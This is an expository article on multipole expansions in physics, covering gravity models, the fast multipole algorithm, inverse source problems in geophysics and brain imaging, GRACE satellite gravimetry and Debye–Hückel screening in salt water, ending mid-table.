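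Placing the Earth's centre of mass just 57 metres too near the Moon or too far from it would change the predicted potential there as much as ignoring the Earth's equatorial bulge. Geodesists put the origin of their gravity models at the centre of mass, which sets the three moments of order 1 to zero. According to SPENVIS's *Gravity models*, part of the European Space Agency's information system on the space environment, the potential is difficult to measure directly, so they usually track satellites precisely and fit the other moments to many of these observations.

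The number of orders that matter drops quickly with height. For EGM2008, a model of the Earth's gravity, the suggested cut-off is order 90 for a satellite 7,331 km from the Earth's centre, order 20 at 12,270 km and order 12 for the GPS satellites at 26,600 km. These cut-offs keep 8,281, 441 and 169 coefficients respectively.

The Sun is much rounder than the Earth. Its quadrupole moment, divided by its mass and the square of its radius, is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷. For a Sun-like star four light years away, the quadrupole would alter the potential by about 7 parts in 10²³, far below the limit of one part in 10¹⁵ for a star of that size and any shape.

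### An algorithm that uses the bound

A simulation of N stars or N charged atoms must find the force on each one from all the others, and the number of pairs grows as N². *A Fast Algorithm for Particle Simulations* (Greengard and Rokhlin, 1987) used the multipole expansion to reduce the work to an amount proportional to N. Earlier programs had replaced distant clusters by point masses at their centres of mass. Greengard and Rokhlin kept further moments and bounded the error, which let them choose the precision in advance.

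For 1,000 observers far from a group of 1,000 charges, direct summation takes a million steps. With 20 moments, it takes 20,000 steps to compute the moments from the charges and another 20,000 to evaluate the expansion for all the observers. The same moments can be used for every observer because they depend only on the source.

In a real simulation the particles are mixed together, and each one is both a source and an observer. Greengard and Rokhlin's 1987 algorithm for particles in a plane handles this in four steps.

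1. It divides the region into four square boxes, divides each of those into four, and continues until the smallest boxes hold only a few particles.
2. Working upwards from the smallest boxes, it computes the moments of each box about the box's own centre. For a larger box, it shifts the moments of its four parts to the new centre and adds them. The shift loses no precision, because a new moment depends only on old moments of the same and lower orders.
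3. Working downwards from the largest boxes, it finds the influence on each box of other boxes of the same size that don't touch it, and turns their moments into a single polynomial for the potential inside the box. This polynomial uses the growing solutions r^l, which are the right ones when the sources lie outside. Each box also inherits the polynomial of the larger box that contains it, so that the algorithm counts no influence twice.
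4. It evaluates the polynomial of each smallest box at the particles inside, and adds the forces from the same box and its immediate neighbours pair by pair.

In step 3, each box receives moments from at most 27 others, regardless of the number of particles N. The number of boxes is proportional to N, so the total work is too.

The boxes come from a grid drawn without regard to their contents. A box may cut a star cluster in half, and at a sufficient distance the moments of that half summarise it as accurately as the moments of the whole cluster summarise the whole. An observer can use the expansion to summarise a chosen region, but it gives no reason to choose a region that holds a star over one that holds half the star and some empty space. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the fact that a star holds together and moves as one body.

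Greengard and Rokhlin tested their multipole method on a VAX-8600 computer, with 20 terms in each expansion and about five digits of accuracy. It was roughly 40 times faster than direct summation for 1,600 particles. For 12,800 particles it took about one minute. They judged direct summation impractical at that size and estimated that it would have taken five hours.

In three dimensions an expansion up to order p has about p² coefficients instead of p, and a box receives moments from as many as 189 others. The simplest way to convert moments into polynomials needs p⁴ operations for each pair of boxes, and a lot of later work aimed to reduce that number. Beatson and Greengard report tests of an improved version at three-digit accuracy with p = 8. It took 8 seconds for 1,000 particles, against 14 for direct summation, and about ten minutes for 64,000 particles, against an estimated sixteen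 hours. The advantage was smaller at ten digits with p = 30, where 40,000 particles took 1,930 seconds against 22,400.

The bound is pessimistic in this setting. Two cubes of equal size with one cube's width between them have a ratio a/r of at most √3/3, or 0.58. By the bound, three-digit accuracy would then require about 13 orders, but the tests used 8. The bound assumes the worst case, with a source in the corner of one cube and an observer at the nearest point of the other, and few pairs of particles are so badly placed.

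## How much about a source can be recovered from outside?

The calculations so far have gone from a source to its field. A distant observer has to infer the source from the field, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. For a static field, an error-free measurement on one tiny patch outside the source is enough to reconstruct the whole outside field, but infinitely many sources could produce that field. With noisy instruments, an observer can recover fewer moments of the source from farther away.

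### The moments and nothing else

Suppose an observer knows the potential at every point of a sphere of radius r around the source. On that sphere the multipole expansion is a sum of the patterns Y_l^m, each with strength M_l^m/r^(l+1). To find one moment, the observer multiplies the potential by the matching pattern and integrates over the sphere, which removes the contributions of all the other patterns. Doing this for every pattern gives every moment, and the moments determine the potential everywhere outside, so the outside field and the moments contain the same information.

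For a continuous source, each moment is an integral over the density:

M_l^m = ∫ ρ(x) s^l Y_l^(−m) d³x

where s is the distance of the point x from the origin. The density can also be written as a sum of patterns, with strengths ρ_l^m(s) that vary with depth. Apart from a constant factor, the integral then reduces to

M_l^m = ∫ ρ_l^m(s) s^(l+2) ds

For each angular pattern of charge, the field outside the source depends on how the charge is distributed in depth only through a single number. For example, an order-2 pattern of charge on a shell of radius a has the same outside field as the same pattern on a shell of radius a/2 with four times as much charge. Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, explain this loss of information by counting variables. The potential on a sphere depends on two variables, so it can determine at most a function of two variables,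 whereas the density depends on three.

### Silent sources

A silent source is a non-zero density that produces no field outside its own region, so all its moments are zero. The functions s^l Y_l^m in the moment integrals obey Laplace's equation. Mathematicians call such functions harmonic, and every harmonic function in a ball is a sum of these. A density in the ball is therefore silent exactly when

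∫ ρ h d³x = 0

for every harmonic function h.

There is a recipe for making such densities. Take any smooth function χ that vanishes outside the region, and let ρ = ∇²χ. Because χ vanishes at the edge, Green's identity (integration by parts in three dimensions) moves the operator ∇² from χ to h:

∫ h ∇²χ d³x = ∫ χ ∇²h d³x = 0

Yurtsever and colleagues prove that the recipe produces every silent source. The potential of a silent source is zero outside the region, and by Poisson's equation the source's density is a constant times the Laplacian of that potential. The potential, suitably scaled, is therefore the χ in the recipe.

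The simplest example is a point charge +q at the centre of a uniform spherical shell of total charge −q. By Gauss's law and symmetry, the field outside the shell is zero. For any harmonic function h, the integral of h times the charge density is q times the value of h at the centre, minus q times the average of h over the shell. That average equals the value at the centre, so the integral is zero.

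The point charge can also be off-centre. If it sits halfway between the centre and the shell, the negative charge on the shell must have six times its average density at the point nearest the charge and two ninths of the average at the farthest. A grounded metal shell takes up this distribution by itself. If we reverse the sign of the shell's charge, the shell alone produces the same outside field as the point charge. By superposition, a suitable layer of charge on a surrounding sphere can replace any source without changing the field outside. Yao, Li and Qian (2026) call this the equivalent source principle in *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry*. Oscillating currents can also produce no outside field, and Li and Wang (2024) construct examples in *Nonradiating Sources of Maxwell's Equations*.

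### Currents in the brain

Neurologists face this problem when they try to locate activity in the brain. Active neurons drive small currents. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the resulting electric potentials on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic field outside the head, which is about a billionth as strong as the Earth's. According to Fokas, Kurylev and Marinakis, in *The Unique Determination of Neuronal Currents in the Brain via Magnetoencephalography*, Hermann von Helmholtz knew by 1853 that such measurements do not determine the currents.

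If the head is a conducting sphere, MEG cannot detect any current element that points along a radius. The element and the return currents it drives through the head look the same after any rotation about that radius, and none of the current circulates around the radius. The magnetic field can therefore only run in circles around the radius. By Ampère's law, the field around each circle is proportional to the current through any surface that the circle bounds. A circle outside the head bounds a surface that lies entirely outside the head, where no current flows, so the field outside the head is zero.

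Fokas and colleagues split the current at each depth into a radial part and two tangential parts. One tangential part spreads out from some points and converges on others, and the other circulates. Only the circulating part affects the measured magnetic field. For each pattern of circulation, the measurements give one weighted integral over depth, as outside measurements do for a static charge density.

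EEG cannot detect a closed loop of neuronal current, because the scalp potential depends only on where the current starts and stops. MEG may detect such a loop. Combining the two measurements removes some but not all of the ambiguity. *Vector-valued Spline Method for the Spherical Multiple-shell Electro-magnetoencephalography Problem* (2021) treats both, and still has to require the smallest possible overall magnitude to make the current unique.

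Fokas and colleagues also show that minimising the current's energy gives a unique answer for MEG. In their solution, the current in a pattern of order l grows as the l-th power of the distance from the centre of the head, so the method places activity near the surface even when the true source is deep. The answer is unique because of the minimum-energy assumption, and nothing about the brain suggests that its currents satisfy that assumption.

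The other common approach assumes that the activity comes from a few small spots, each acting as a current dipole, and fits their positions and strengths. *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) recommends this when a few focal sources are plausible, as in the brain's first response to a sound or the spikes between epileptic seizures. If the activity is spread over a wide network, the fit still returns a few spots.

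### What geologists have to assume

Geologists who measure gravity at the surface to find out what lies below face the same ambiguity. Mass is never negative, which rules out some of the alternatives and sets a minimum size for the source. For example, two equal stars of total mass M, each a distance a from their midpoint, have a quadrupole moment of Ma². No body of mass M could match it if the body fit inside a ball of radius less than a around the same point. But positivity is far from enough to determine the density, as Yurtsever and colleagues point out, because a ball and a hollow spherical shell of equal mass have the same field outside them.

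An observer cannot tell a uniform Earth from one with a dense core by measuring its static external field. Part of the evidence for a dense core comes from the precession of the Earth's axis, which the Sun and Moon cause by pulling on the equatorial bulge. The rate of precession depends on the Earth's moment of inertia, which is about 0.33 times its mass times the square of its radius, compared with 0.4 for a uniform ball.

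Knowing the density in advance helps much more. Suppose a geologist finds from a survey that a trillion kilograms are missing underground. The cause could be a large body slightly lighter than the surrounding rock or a small one that is much lighter. If the geologist knows that the body is a ball of salt, 300 kilograms per cubic metre lighter than the rock, its radius must be about 930 metres. If the difference were only 100 kilograms per cubic metre, the radius would be about 1,340 metres.

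Yao and colleagues state when this works for bodies of other shapes. The geologist must know the density difference, and must measure the strength of gravity on at least part of a suitable surface around the region. The shape is then unique under any one of these conditions:

- The difference is the same throughout the body, and a straight line from the body's centre of gravity to any point of the body stays inside it.
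- The difference is the same throughout, and every vertical line that meets the body crosses it in one unbroken segment. Any other fixed direction would do as well.
- The lines satisfy the same condition, and the difference varies from place to place but not along the lines.
- The body is convex, and the difference is positive everywhere.

These conditions reduce the unknown to something the data can determine. The shape of a body without holes or overhangs can be described by one distance for each direction, which is a function of two variables, like the field on a sphere. Yurtsever and colleagues reach a similar result when the density depends only on distance from the centre, although they give a full proof only for shapes close to a sphere. Real deposits may not satisfy these conditions, and gravity data alone can't show whether they do.

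Knowing where the sources are also helps. *A uniqueness theorem in potential theory with implications for tomography-assisted inversion* (2017) shows that if sources lie in separate regions with known boundaries, for example from a scan, the outside field determines the potential due to each region. Suppose that, for two regions, two assignments of charge fit the data. Switching from one assignment to the other changes each region's potential, and the two changes must cancel at every point outside both regions. Define a function that equals the first change outside the first region and minus the second change outside the second region. These definitions agree where they overlap, and together they cover all of space. The function is harmonic everywhere and fades to zero far away, so it must be zero. An observer could therefore find the total charge of each region, but not how the charge is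 arranged within it.

An even stronger assumption is that the source consists of finitely many point masses. Yurtsever and colleagues prove that at most one such arrangement can produce a given outside field. This is consistent with the existence of silent sources because a finite set of points can only approximate a silent density, so its outside field is never exactly zero, though it can be extremely small. For example, a mass M at the centre of a cube has the same multipole moments up to order 3 as eight masses of M/8 at the corners, each a distance b from the centre. At a distance of 10b, the potentials of the two arrangements differ by at most 4 parts in 100,000. An observer whose instrument is less precise than that can't tell them apart, despite the theorem.

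### A small patch is enough in principle

In principle, an observer can determine a source's moments from error-free measurements of its potential on a small patch of a sphere around it. The potential outside the source is an analytic function, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. If an analytic function is zero on a small patch, it is zero everywhere connected to the patch. Yurtsever and colleagues apply this to a sphere around the source to show that a potential that vanishes on any patch of the sphere vanishes on the whole sphere, and hence everywhere outside it. If two sources have the same potential on the patch, the difference between their potentials is zero there, so the sources have the same outside field and the same moments. Error-free measurements over one square metre of a sphere at orbital height would, in principle, determine the gravity above every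 mountain range on Earth.

Extending a function from a patch in this way is called analytic continuation. It doesn't reveal silent sources, because it yields only the outside field. For example, continuing the outside potential of a uniform ball inwards gives q/r all the way to the centre, which is the potential of a point charge and not of the ball. Epp, Kopytov and Mitrofanova therefore claim too much in *Inverse Problem for Static Electromagnetic Field in a Dipole Approximation* when they write that the field and all its derivatives at one point would determine the field in the whole of space, and so the charge density too.

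In their own, more modest calculation, they assume that the source is a point with a charge and a dipole moment, and that the observer knows the field and its first derivatives at one distant point. This gives five equations for five unknowns: the charge, two components of the dipole moment and two coordinates of the source in the plane that contains the field, the dipole and the source. The equations generally have two solutions, so two different sources in different places match the same measurements.

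Measurement errors make continuation much less useful. Alessandrini, Rondi and colleagues (2009), in *The stability for the Cauchy problem for elliptic equations*, discuss an example that Jacques Hadamard published in 1923. In the half-plane y > 0, the function

u = (1/n²) sin(nx) sinh(ny)

obeys Laplace's equation for any whole number n. Along the edge y = 0 its value is zero and its slope is at most 1/n. For n = 20 the slope never exceeds 0.05, yet at y = 1 the function reaches about 600,000. For n = 100 the slope never exceeds 0.01, and the function reaches about 10³⁹. An observer whose instrument can't detect a slope of 0.05 at the edge can't rule out either of these additions to the potential.

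A prior limit on the size of the potential makes the problem manageable. Along with other results, Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, calculates how many digits survive for functions of a complex variable, whose real parts obey Laplace's equation in the plane. Suppose the observer knows such a function to d digits on a disc of radius 1, and knows a limit on its size out to radius R. At a distance r from the centre, the data then determine the function to

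d (1 − log r / log R)

digits, so half the digits remain at r = √R. Continuation along a narrow strip is far worse. If the data cover the end of a strip of width 2, then 2π units along it the number of correct digits has shrunk by a factor of about 15,000. Three correct digits there would require 45,000 at the start.

Alessandrini and colleagues find the same distinction for Laplace's equation and similar equations. In the interior of a region, the error in the reconstructed solution shrinks as a power of the measurement error ε. Up to the edge farthest from the data, it may shrink only as 1/log(1/ε). In that case, an observer who measures to one part in a million would have to measure to one part in a million million to halve the error.

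### Noise and distance

An observer with detectors all around the source avoids extrapolating sideways but still has to deal with noise. Put n detectors on each unit of area of a sphere of radius r, and suppose each one measures the outward field with an independent random error of size σ. A moment M with pattern Y contributes

(l + 1) M Y / r^(l+2)

to the outward field, one power of r weaker than its contribution to the potential. The observer estimates M by weighting each reading by the value of the pattern at that point. The square of the signal-to-noise ratio is then the sum, over all the detectors, of the squared ratio of signal to error at each one. A solid angle dΩ contains nr² dΩ detectors, so the sum becomes an integral:

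SNR² = ∫ (n r²/σ²) [(l + 1) M Y / r^(l+2)]² dΩ

SNR = (l + 1) |M| √(nC) / (σ r^(l+1))

where C is the integral of Y² over all directions. Each order therefore fades as r^−(l+1). Even the total fades, as 1/r, although the number of detectors grows as r².

By Gauss's law, the flux through a sphere enclosing the source is the same at every radius r, but the error in measuring it grows in proportion to r. With n detectors per unit area, each detector covers an area 1/n, so an independent error of σ in its field reading contributes an error of σ/n to the flux. The errors of all 4πr²n detectors combine to about σr√(4π/n).

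Suppose the source is a single charge at a distance a from the origin, and the observer can measure the total to one part in a million at r = 10a. If the density of detectors stays the same, the observer can measure these moments with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1:

| Distance r | Signal-to-noise ratio of the total | Highest measurable order | Moments up to that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | 1,000,000 | 6 | 49 |
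| 100a | 100,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 1,000a | 10,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000a | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The dipole moment becomes undetectable above the noise at about 3,400a, and the total at about 10,000,000a. This ratio gives the number of moments an observer can measure, whereas the truncation bound gives the number needed to predict the field to a given accuracy. The calculation is also optimistic. With a fixed number of detectors, the ratio for every order would fall by another factor of r. If the detectors shared an error, such as a faulty calibration, adding more of them would not reduce it.

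### Weighing water from orbit

Satellites that measure the Earth's gravity show how quickly the higher orders fade. The GRACE Follow-On satellites, which NASA and German partners launched in 2018, fly at an altitude of about 490 km, according to NASA JPL's *GRACEFO L2 JPL MONTHLY 0060*. The strength of order l in the potential at that height, compared with its strength at the ground, is

(6,371 / 6,861)^(l+1)

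where the two numbers are distances from the Earth's centre in kilometres. For order 10 the factor is 0.44, for order 60 it is 0.011, and for order 100 it is 0.00056, or about 6 parts in 10,000. Order 100 describes features about 200 km across. To map such features at ground level, analysts have to multiply what the satellites detect by nearly 1,800, and this multiplies the errors too.

The satellites detect gravity through their motion. Two of them follow the same orbit, about 220 km apart. When the leading one approaches an extra mass, such as a glacier, the mass pulls it ahead and the gap widens (L.A. Times, *This JPL satellite mission is burning through its funding*, 2026). The first pair of GRACE satellites, launched in 2002, used microwaves to detect changes of one micron in the gap. The newer pair also carries a laser instrument that is 20 to 30 times more precise.

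Every month, analysts turn the distance measurements into a list of moments. GFZ, the German Research Centre for Geosciences, publishes one version up to order 60 and another up to order 96 for months when the satellites' tracks cover the Earth well enough. Order 96 corresponds to features about 210 km across, but noise dominates the highest orders, so analysts smooth the maps. *Reconstructing GRACE Terrestrial Water Storage with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a resolution of roughly 300 km after smoothing.

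Month-to-month changes in gravity over land come mainly from moving water, which hydrologists treat as a thin layer at the Earth's surface. This assumption removes the ambiguity about depth, because once the water is confined to a sphere, the moments can determine the amount at each point. Maps made this way show how much water a region has gained or lost, but separating groundwater from soil moisture and snow requires other data.

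A successor, GRACE-C, is due to launch in December 2028 with the laser as its main instrument. The European Space Agency plans its own pair of satellites for 2032, according to a press release of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, *Entwicklung von zentraler Komponente abgeschlossen* (2026). If errors in the distance were the only problem, a 20- to 30-fold gain in precision would offset the fading of only about 40 to 46 further orders. In practice, the monthly maps also contain errors from the accelerometers and from models of the tides and atmosphere, which a better laser does not fix. A lower orbit would strengthen the signal. At 250 km, order 100 keeps about 2 per cent of its strength, some 36 times as much as at 490 km, but the denser air would bring the satellites down sooner.

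## How does matter with mobile charges hide a charge?

As an observer moves away from a source in a vacuum, noise hides the higher moments first and the total charge last. In a medium with mobile charges, even the total charge becomes undetectable beyond a distance that depends on the medium. For example, a positive charge q in salt water attracts negative ions and repels positive ones, while thermal motion stops the negative ions from settling on it. On average, a diffuse cloud with a total charge of exactly −q surrounds q.

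### Debye and Hückel's equation

Debye and Hückel (1923), in *The theory of electrolytes. I. Freezing point depression and related phenomena*, worked out the shape of this cloud to explain why dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water by less than it would if the salt's ions moved independently. In dilute solutions the shortfall grew roughly as the square root or cube root of the concentration. An earlier theory by Ghosh attributed it to electric forces between ions spaced at their average distance, as in a crystal. Debye and Hückel objected that ions in a solution move about, so each has only a slight excess of opposite charge around it.

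Fix a charge q at the origin and let φ be the average potential at a distance r from it. Far away, the solution has n positive and n negative ions per unit volume, with charges +q₀ and −q₀, where q₀ is the charge of a proton. Bringing a positive ion to a point where the potential is φ takes an energy q₀φ. By Boltzmann's principle, the chance of finding an ion at a point falls exponentially with the energy required, measured in units of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The densities of the two kinds of ion are therefore

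n₊ = n e^(−q₀φ/kT)

n₋ = n e^(q₀φ/kT)

and the charge density is

ρ = q₀(n₊ − n₋) = −2nq₀ sinh(q₀φ/kT)

The potential must also obey Poisson's equation. In Gaussian units, and in a liquid whose molecules weaken electric fields by a factor ε (about 80 for water), this is ∇²φ = −4πρ/ε. Substituting for ρ gives the Poisson–Boltzmann equation:

∇²φ = (8πnq₀/ε) sinh(q₀φ/kT)

The equation is approximate because it uses the average potential, ignoring how an ion that arrives at a point disturbs its neighbours. Milner had tried to sum over all possible arrangements of the ions, but the mathematics was too difficult.

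Where q₀φ is much smaller than kT, sinh x is nearly x, and the equation becomes linear:

∇²φ = κ²φ, with κ² = 8πnq₀²/(εkT)

In the vacuum outside a source, the potential at a point equals its average over a sphere centred on that point, provided the sphere encloses none of the source. In the solution, where the potential is positive, it is lower than this average because the ions around the point carry a net negative charge.

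Around a single charge the potential depends only on r, and the linear equation reduces to d²(rφ)/dr² = κ²(rφ). Its solutions are e^(−κr)/r and e^(κr)/r. The growing solution can't describe a potential that vanishes far away, and very close to q the potential must be q/(εr), so

φ = (q/ε) e^(−κr)/r

This has the same form as the Yukawa potential, although every pair of charges still interacts by Coulomb's law. The length 1/κ is the Debye length.

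The cloud's potential at the origin is −qκ/ε, the same as if all its charge sat on a shell of radius 1/κ. An ion's energy in its cloud is therefore proportional to κ, which is proportional to the square root of the concentration. For a simple salt such as potassium chloride at 0.01 moles per litre, the theory predicts that the freezing point falls 3.8 per cent less than it would if the ions were independent. At four times the concentration, the predicted shortfall doubles, if one neglects the size of the ions.

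### How far the charge remains visible

For a salt with singly charged ions in water at 0 °C, Debye and Hückel's formula gives a Debye length of 0.306 nanometres divided by the square root of the concentration in moles per litre. At 0.1 molar this is 0.97 nm, and LibreTexts' *Debye–Hückel Theory* gives 0.96 nm at 300 K. Doubly charged ions contribute four times as much to κ², so magnesium sulphate has half the Debye length of table salt at the same concentration.

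The same formula applies to ionised gases, with ε = 1. The ionosphere, the ionised upper part of the atmosphere, has about 10¹² electrons and as many ions per cubic metre, at around 1,000 K. Its Debye length is about 1.5 millimetres.

At ten Debye lengths, the potential is 0.005 per cent of its value in pure water. An observer who can detect a millionth of the unscreened potential can no longer detect the charge beyond about 14 Debye lengths, or 13 nm in 0.1 molar salt water. An instrument ten times as sensitive would extend the range by only 2.2 nm, whereas in a vacuum it would detect the potential from ten times as far away.

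The linear equation is accurate far from the charge, where the observer is likely to be, but less accurate close to it. Around a single ion in 0.1 molar salt water, q₀φ/kT is about 0.25 at a distance of 1 nm, and replacing sinh x by x gives an error of one per cent. At 0.4 nm, roughly as close as another ion can come, the error is about 24 per cent of the linear value. The formula for the Debye length fails at high concentrations, and Skarmoutsos and Mossa (2025), in *Length scales in electrolytes*, discuss experiments in which the screening length grows with concentration.

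### Where the charge goes

In the linear theory, Poisson's equation gives the charge density of the cloud as

ρ = −(εκ²/4π) φ = −(qκ²/4π) e^(−κr)/r

A thin shell of radius r and thickness dr has volume 4πr² dr, so its charge is −qκ² r e^(−κr) dr. Adding up all the shells gives the charge of the cloud:

−q ∫ κ² r e^(−κr) dr = −q

where r runs from zero to infinity. If the sum stops at radius r, the charge inside, including q itself, is

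Q(r) = q (1 + κr) e^(−κr)

In salt water, a sphere centred on a charge q encloses a net charge of 74 per cent of q at a radius of one Debye length and 0.05 per cent at ten. Gauss's law holds exactly, and the flux falls because the enclosed charge approaches zero. The flux of a Yukawa force falls to the same percentages at one and ten times its range, although the source inside the sphere stays the same.

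Suppose a spherical drop of salt water floats in a vacuum, and its ions have a total charge of zero. If we put a charge q in the drop, the cloud that screens it takes −q from the rest of the liquid. Charge is conserved, so this leaves an excess of +q behind. Brydges and Martin's review of proved results, *Coulomb systems at low density* (1998), describes how mobile charges expel such an excess to the boundary. The excess collects in a layer about one Debye length thick at the drop's surface.

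The flux through a sphere around the whole drop therefore still gives q. But if the charge is many Debye lengths from the surface, the layer is almost uniform wherever the charge is in the drop, so an observer outside measures almost exactly the field of a charge q at the drop's centre. Without the ions, the dipole and higher moments would depend on the charge's position.

### Perfect screening

The cloud's charge is −q even without the linear approximation. By Gauss's law, the charge within a radius r is proportional to r² times the average outward field at that radius. If the field falls faster than 1/r², the enclosed charge tends to zero as r increases, so the cloud contains −q. The field given by the full Poisson–Boltzmann equation falls this fast because the potential far from q is small enough for the linear equation to apply.

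Brydges and Martin review stronger results, called sum rules, which don't depend on the average-potential approximation. Hold any set of ions fixed, and let ρ be the average excess charge density, including the fixed ions themselves. If correlations between the mobile ions decay exponentially with distance, then

∫ h ρ d³x = 0

for every harmonic polynomial h, so every multipole moment of the fixed ions and their cloud together is zero.

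To see why, suppose one moment were not zero. The average potential would then have a tail that fell only as a power of the distance. Distant ions would respond to this tail, so the disturbance in their density would also fall as a power of the distance, contradicting the exponential decay. The rule for the total charge requires weaker assumptions and probably holds in all uniform phases of such systems, including quantum ones. Exponential decay, however, fails in quantum systems, as Brydges and Martin explain.

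In a vacuum, a source whose multipole moments are all zero produces no field outside itself. The moments of the fixed ions and their cloud together are also all zero, but the cloud has no outer edge, so an observer at any distance is inside it. A faint field remains because the small part of the cloud farther out than the observer does not contribute to the cancellation.

Perfect screening also limits how much the net charge of a region fluctuates. A ball of radius one micrometre in 0.001 molar salt water contains about five million ions. If they moved independently, the net charge in the ball would typically be about 2,200 proton charges, positive or negative. But the cloud around each ion cancels its charge, and an ion deep inside the ball has its whole cloud inside too, so only ions within a few Debye lengths of the surface contribute. In Debye–Hückel theory, the mean square of the net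 charge is q₀² times the number of ions in a layer half a Debye length thick over the ball's surface. The typical net charge is then about 270 proton charges. It grows in proportion to the ball's radius, whereas for independent ions it would grow as the radius to the power 1.5.

An exact version of this constraint is the Stillinger–Lovett rule. Let C(r) be the average product of the charge densities at two points a distance r apart. Then

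∫ r² C(r) d³x = −3εkT/(2π)

The right-hand side contains the temperature and the dielectric constant, but not the size, charge or concentration of the ions. Brydges and Martin treat the rule as equivalent to the statement that a medium completely screens a weak charge spread over a large enough region.

### What the proofs require

The sum rules assume that correlations decay quickly, and for a long time this rested on Debye and Hückel's approximation. Brydges gave a rigorous proof in 1978 for some systems, and Brydges and Federbush (1980), in *Debye screening*, widened its scope. Brydges and Martin combine these and later results into one theorem for classical particles of two kinds that repel each other at short range. It has four main conditions:

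- The two kinds of charge have a rational ratio, such as +2 to −1.
- The charges balance when one weights each kind by its activity, which is roughly the density it would have without interactions.
- The walls are grounded, so the potential is zero there. The boundary conditions in the proof are somewhat artificial.
- Few particles fit in a volume the size of their hard core, and very many fit in a cube whose side is one Debye length. The number in the cube must be large even after one multiplies it by a factor that allows for opposite charges sticking together in pairs.

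All correlations then decay exponentially, over a length close to the Debye length. In *Debye Screening for Jellium and Other Coulomb Systems*, Imbrie (1983) removed the first condition and extended the proof to jellium, a model in which one kind of charge is a fixed, smooth background.

The requirement on numbers is hard to meet. In 0.1 molar salt water, a cube one Debye length wide contains on average about 0.05 ions of each sign. At one millionth of a mole per litre it contains about 17, which the factor for pairing reduces to about 3 if the ions have a radius of 0.2 nm. The ionosphere has thousands of electrons in such a cube, but it fails the pairing condition by an enormous margin. In equilibrium at 1,000 K, nearly all its electrons and ions would combine into neutral atoms, and only sunlight keeps them apart. Debye–Hückel theory is still useful well beyond the cases that the theorem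 covers.

With so few ions in a Debye length, the smooth cloud can only be an average over many arrangements. This explains an odd part of the theorem, that two fixed charges of, say, half a unit are also screened from each other in a gas of whole-unit charges. The average charge over many arrangements can be minus one half, even though no single arrangement of whole charges adds up to that. In one dimension, however, whole charges can never cancel the field of a fractional charge, because the field is constant between charges and changes by a whole number of steps at each one.

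### Every order fades at the same rate

Screening also removes the ordering that makes a short list of moments useful in a vacuum. For each pattern Y_l^m, the linear equation ∇²φ = κ²φ allows one solution that fades with distance. For the lowest three orders, its dependence on r is proportional to

l = 0: e^(−κr)/r

l = 1: (e^(−κr)/r) (1 + 1/(κr))

l = 2: (e^(−κr)/r) (1 + 3/(κr) + 3/(κr)²)

Close to the source, where κr is small, the last term in each bracket dominates, and the potentials fall as 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³, as in a vacuum. Many Debye lengths away, every bracket tends to 1, and the same happens at higher orders, so all the multipole potentials fall as e^(−κr)/r. Radiation similarly removes the ordering of multipoles by how fast they fall with distance.

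The reason is easiest to see with two charges of equal magnitude on a line through the observer, one 2a closer than the other. In a vacuum, their potentials become nearly equal in strength as the observer moves away, but in the solution the nearer charge's potential is stronger by a factor of at least e^(2κa) at any distance.

Take the charges +2q at z = a and +q at z = −a again, and compare the potential at a distance r on the positive side with that at the same distance on the negative side. The ratio depends on r as follows:

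| Distance r | Ratio in a vacuum | Ratio in a solution with κa = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10a | 1.069 | 1.73 |
| 100a | 1.007 | 1.69 |
| Limit of large r | 1 | 1.68 |

In general, a charge qᵢ at distance sᵢ from the origin, in a direction that makes an angle γᵢ with the observer's, is nearer to a distant observer than the origin by sᵢ cos γᵢ. If ions can move freely through the source, its potential far away is therefore

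φ ≈ (e^(−κr)/(εr)) Σ qᵢ e^(κsᵢ cos γᵢ)

The sum depends on direction but not on distance. In *Effective interactions and phase behaviour for a model clay suspension*, Trizac, Bocquet and colleagues derive this kind of result for thin bodies and apply it to Laponite, a clay made of discs 30 nm across and 1 nm thick. In 0.01 molar salt, the Debye length is about a fifth of a disc's radius. At any given large distance from the disc's centre, the linear theory gives a potential about ten times as strong in the plane of the disc as directly above its flat face.

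The number of moments an observer needs thus depends on the source's size relative to the Debye length, and hardly at all on the distance. When the source's radius a is much smaller than 1/κ, order l in the sum above contributes at most about (κa)^l / (1·3·5·…·(2l − 1)) relative to the total. For κa = 0.1, this is 10 per cent for the dipole and 0.3 per cent for the quadrupole. For a charge at the edge of a source with κa = 5, an observer in the same direction needs all orders up to 7, or 64 numbers, to predict the potential to one per cent. In a vacuum, one number, the total charge, would be enough beyond about 100a.

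This dependence on direction is hard to detect, or even to compute, because the whole potential is so faint. *Screened Coulomb interactions of general macroions with nonzero particle volume* (2020) gives an expansion in which a factor (κr)² offsets the factor 1/r² in the quadrupole term. Checking the far-field pattern numerically meant resolving potentials well below 10⁻⁸, while the potential near the particle's surface was about 10⁻².

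Direction can also be ignored when a molecule is nearly round and rotates freely, because the average of every pattern above l = 0 over all directions is zero. *Viscosity and Diffusion* (2011), a study of protein solutions, therefore models proteins as slightly stretched spheres and neglects the higher multipoles, although their contributions fade no faster than that of the total charge. *Exact Screening-Ranged Expansions for Many-Body Electrostatics* (2025) treats several charged spheres together and ranks the contributions to their energy by screening order. The higher screening orders include both higher moments and the effects of additional spheres.

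A distant observer can learn even less about a highly charged body. A Laponite disc carries some 700 to 1,000 negative charges, too many for the linear equation to hold near its surface. Farther out the linear equation applies again, but with a smaller effective charge. When the Debye length equals the disc's radius, Trizac and colleagues estimate an effective charge of about 100, which no longer depends on the true charge. Even a perfect measurement of the faint tail therefore couldn't distinguish a disc with 700 charges from one with 1,000.

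### A silent source in salt water

A charge +q at the centre of a uniform shell of charge −q and radius a is silent in a vacuum. Suppose now that salt water fills the shell as well as its surroundings, and that ions can pass freely through the shell. The central charge contributes q e^(−κr)/(εr) to the potential outside. By Carimalo's result for Yukawa shells, with λ replaced by κ, the shell acts as a point charge of −q sinh(κa)/(κa) at its centre. The total is

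φ = (q_eff/ε) e^(−κr)/r, with q_eff = q (1 − sinh(κa)/(κa))

| Shell radius in Debye lengths (κa) | Effective charge q_eff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0017q |
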